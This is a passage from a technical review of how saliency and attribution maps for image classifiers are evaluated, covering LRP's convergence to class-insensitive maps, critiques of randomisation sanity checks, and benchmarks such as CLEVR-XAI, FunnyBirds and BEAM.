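In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf confirmed that a bug in the earlier code had kept the Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps unchanged even after the early layers became random. The objection still holds, because in their own test the Guided Backprop map didn't change when they randomised the last layer. They found a similar problem with LRP and Excitation Backprop.

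### Why non-negative rules can lose the class

The cause is the same property that makes α1β0 maps non-negative. In each layer, the rule acts as a matrix in which each column holds the shares of relevance that one neuron sends to the neurons below. All entries are non-negative, and without biases each column adds up to 1. The map is the product of these matrices, applied to the relevance at the top.

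Suppose the top layer has one neuron for "tiger cat" and one for "boxer", and every layer has the same matrix:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cat neuron sends 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.3 to the second, while the boxer neuron sends 0.4 and 0.6. Going further down gives these two maps:

| Layers passed | Map for "tiger cat" | Map for "boxer" |
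|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

Each layer leaves only 30% of the difference between the maps, because each new column is an average of the old ones and so lies between them. Sixt and colleagues picture the columns as the sides of a cone that narrows with every layer. In the limit, the product becomes a rank-1 matrix, whose columns are all multiples of one vector. The resulting map is then the same, apart from its scale, whatever relevance enters at the top. RMA doesn't depend on scale, so the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" would get the same score against any given mask.

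Negative entries can prevent this. The columns (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) also sum to 1, but after two layers they give (2.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 2.5), which are further apart than the starting maps.

Sixt and colleagues proved convergence for any sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, unless the limit has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. Real networks have finitely many layers, so the later ones may keep some influence. Convolutions also slow convergence. If a filter covers only one position, relevance from different positions never mixes, and convergence happens separately at each position. Overlapping filters gradually spread the convergence across the image.

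One experiment tested this convergence in practice by replacing the relevance at a late layer with pairs of random vectors and comparing the results at lower layers. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all the modified backward methods made the vectors almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. These methods included α2β1, which shows that allowing negative relevance doesn't always prevent convergence. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, didn't converge. Removing that interaction made it converge.

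They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. For the converging methods, the two were almost identical. In one image with a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the α1β0 maps for the two animals looked the same. This fault is easy to miss in datasets with one main object per image, because a map that always highlights that object looks right.

### Does CLEVR-XAI answer the objection?

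Sixt and colleagues also tested a network with six layers, and α1β0 reached a median cosine similarity above 0.999999. That seriously weakens Arras and colleagues' reply that the effect may need far more layers than the 12 in their own network.

A better reply is that LRP's maps highlight the object the question asks about, but they could do so even if the explained answer had no effect on them. The shares in each matrix depend on the neurons' activations as well as their weights, and the question changes the activations. The matrices therefore differ between questions, and the vector their product converges to can differ too. LRP's high score is evidence that its maps reflect activity in the later layers, but not that they reflect why the network answered "brown" instead of "red".

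A direct test would keep the image and question fixed and compare the maps for those two answers. RMA can't replace this test, because both maps could lie entirely on the queried ball and score 1.

A common remedy for maps that look alike for every class is to use the ε-rule in the last layers. Sixt and colleagues found that this made VGG-16 maps depend on the later layers again, though only by making whole areas stronger or weaker. On CLEVR-XAI, using the ε-rule in the last three layers left LRP's scores the same or slightly lower. This also suggests that the benchmark does not reward sensitivity to the answer, since the change should otherwise have raised the scores.

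Arras and colleagues also question how much maps for different classes should differ. An ordinary classifier processes an image in much the same way for every class until its final layer, so some similarity is natural. This reasonably accounts for maps that are broadly alike, but nearly identical maps for a cat and a spaniel can't explain why one score is higher than the other.

### Doubts about the randomisation tests

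Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, turned the criticism on the tests. Most of them had helped to invent LRP, so they had a stake in the result, but their main argument is mathematical. The tests often compare maps with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

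where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. For two independent noise maps, the covariance is 0 on average. If both variances are 1 and $C_2$ is 0.01, the factor is about 0.005. The test rewards low similarity, so pure noise passes with an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do so well.

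Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure, because randomising the top layers leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so the lake should stay irrelevant. In a ResNet, connections that skip layers carry much of the signal past the randomised part. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after remained clearly correlated, so a faithful map shouldn't have changed completely.

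They then compared the methods by blurring patches of each image and recording the effect on the output. Guided Backprop and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients. The randomisation test had ranked the two groups in the opposite order.

The task also affects how much maps from trained and random networks differ. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, both the gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the right object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. A map may also look unchanged when the calculation behind it has changed. *Playing the Network Backward* compares the routes that relevance takes through the network. These routes differed between trained and randomised networks even where the final maps were similar.

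These results are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change under randomisation. They don't refute Sixt and colleagues, whose comparison of two classes leaves the network intact. Binder and colleagues accept that a good method should be sensitive to the learned weights. Their example of structure that survives randomisation used the γ-rule and ε = 0 instead of α1β0, so it is weak evidence about the version of LRP that scored highest on CLEVR-XAI.

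### Answer keys that come from the network

*FunnyBirds*, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, scores attribution maps against the network's behaviour instead of an object mask, which is the same for every network. The dataset contains rendered images of 50 species of artificial birds, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To measure how much the beak matters, they render the same bird without it and record how far the class score falls. They then compare the drop for each part with the total relevance on that part. If a network ignores beaks, a map that highlights the beak scores lower, although the same map could still have an RMA of 1 against a mask of the whole bird.

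Removing parts often produces images unlike any the network has seen, so the class score may drop because the image is unfamiliar. Hesse and colleagues avoid this by including birds with missing parts in the 50,000 training images. They also test the assumption behind mask-based scores, that the network does not depend on the background, by removing background objects and counting how many removals lower the class score by less than 5%.

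Their answer key treats each part as if it acted alone, a weakness they acknowledge. Suppose either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species. Removing only one of them doesn't change the prediction, so both get zero importance, even though removing both would ruin it.

*BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027), presented at the ICPR conference in August 2026, goes further by building the network by hand. The researchers choose the calculation, so they know exactly what each pixel contributes. They found that attribution methods explained positive and negative contributions unequally well and misrepresented non-linear relations. The methods also highlighted every instance of a concept when only some contributed to the output. In a CLEVR scene, such a method would highlight all the spheres when only one mattered. Scoring against the target's mask would reveal this error,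 but scoring against the mask of all objects would not.

The last finding was that the methods didn't show when an input belonged to a class because some feature was absent, which is harder to capture with any mask. Hand-built networks provide the most certain ground truth, but it is still unclear how well results on them apply to networks that learn from data.

A simpler check, which needs no exact answer key, is to see whether a method's maps differ between two networks known to solve the task in different ways, such as Belsare and colleagues' pair.

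### Do the measures agree?

The choice of measure would matter less if all measures ranked explanations similarly. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared 14 measures on nine attribution methods and three dummy maps: random noise, an edge detector and a fixed blob in the centre. They used 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The measures covered faithfulness, stability under small changes to the image, simplicity of the map and sensitivity to randomisation. None measured localisation, so the study doesn't directly show how RMA relates to these measures.

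They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they agree on the order of as many pairs of methods as they disagree on. They found no significant correlation between measures of different kinds, which is unsurprising because a simple map needn't be faithful or stable. More troublingly, no two faithfulness measures agreed significantly across all the networks and image collections.

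Much of the trouble comes from the choice of replacement for a removed pixel. Stassin and colleagues tried black, white and two kinds of random value. For pixel flipping, changing the replacement sometimes brought τ below 0.2, meaning only about 60% of pairs of methods kept the same order. Replacing whole patches was much more consistent, with τ always above 0.85.

No faithfulness measure consistently ranked all three dummy maps at the bottom. With ResNet-50, both pixel flipping and its patch-based version ranked random noise highly. Noise also did well in the randomisation tests, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument.

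A faithfulness test can therefore give a map a misleading score, just as comparison with a mask can. On ViT-B/16, the settings with the best localisation did worse at pixel flipping. This would be stronger evidence against the maps if it held for several replacement pixel values.
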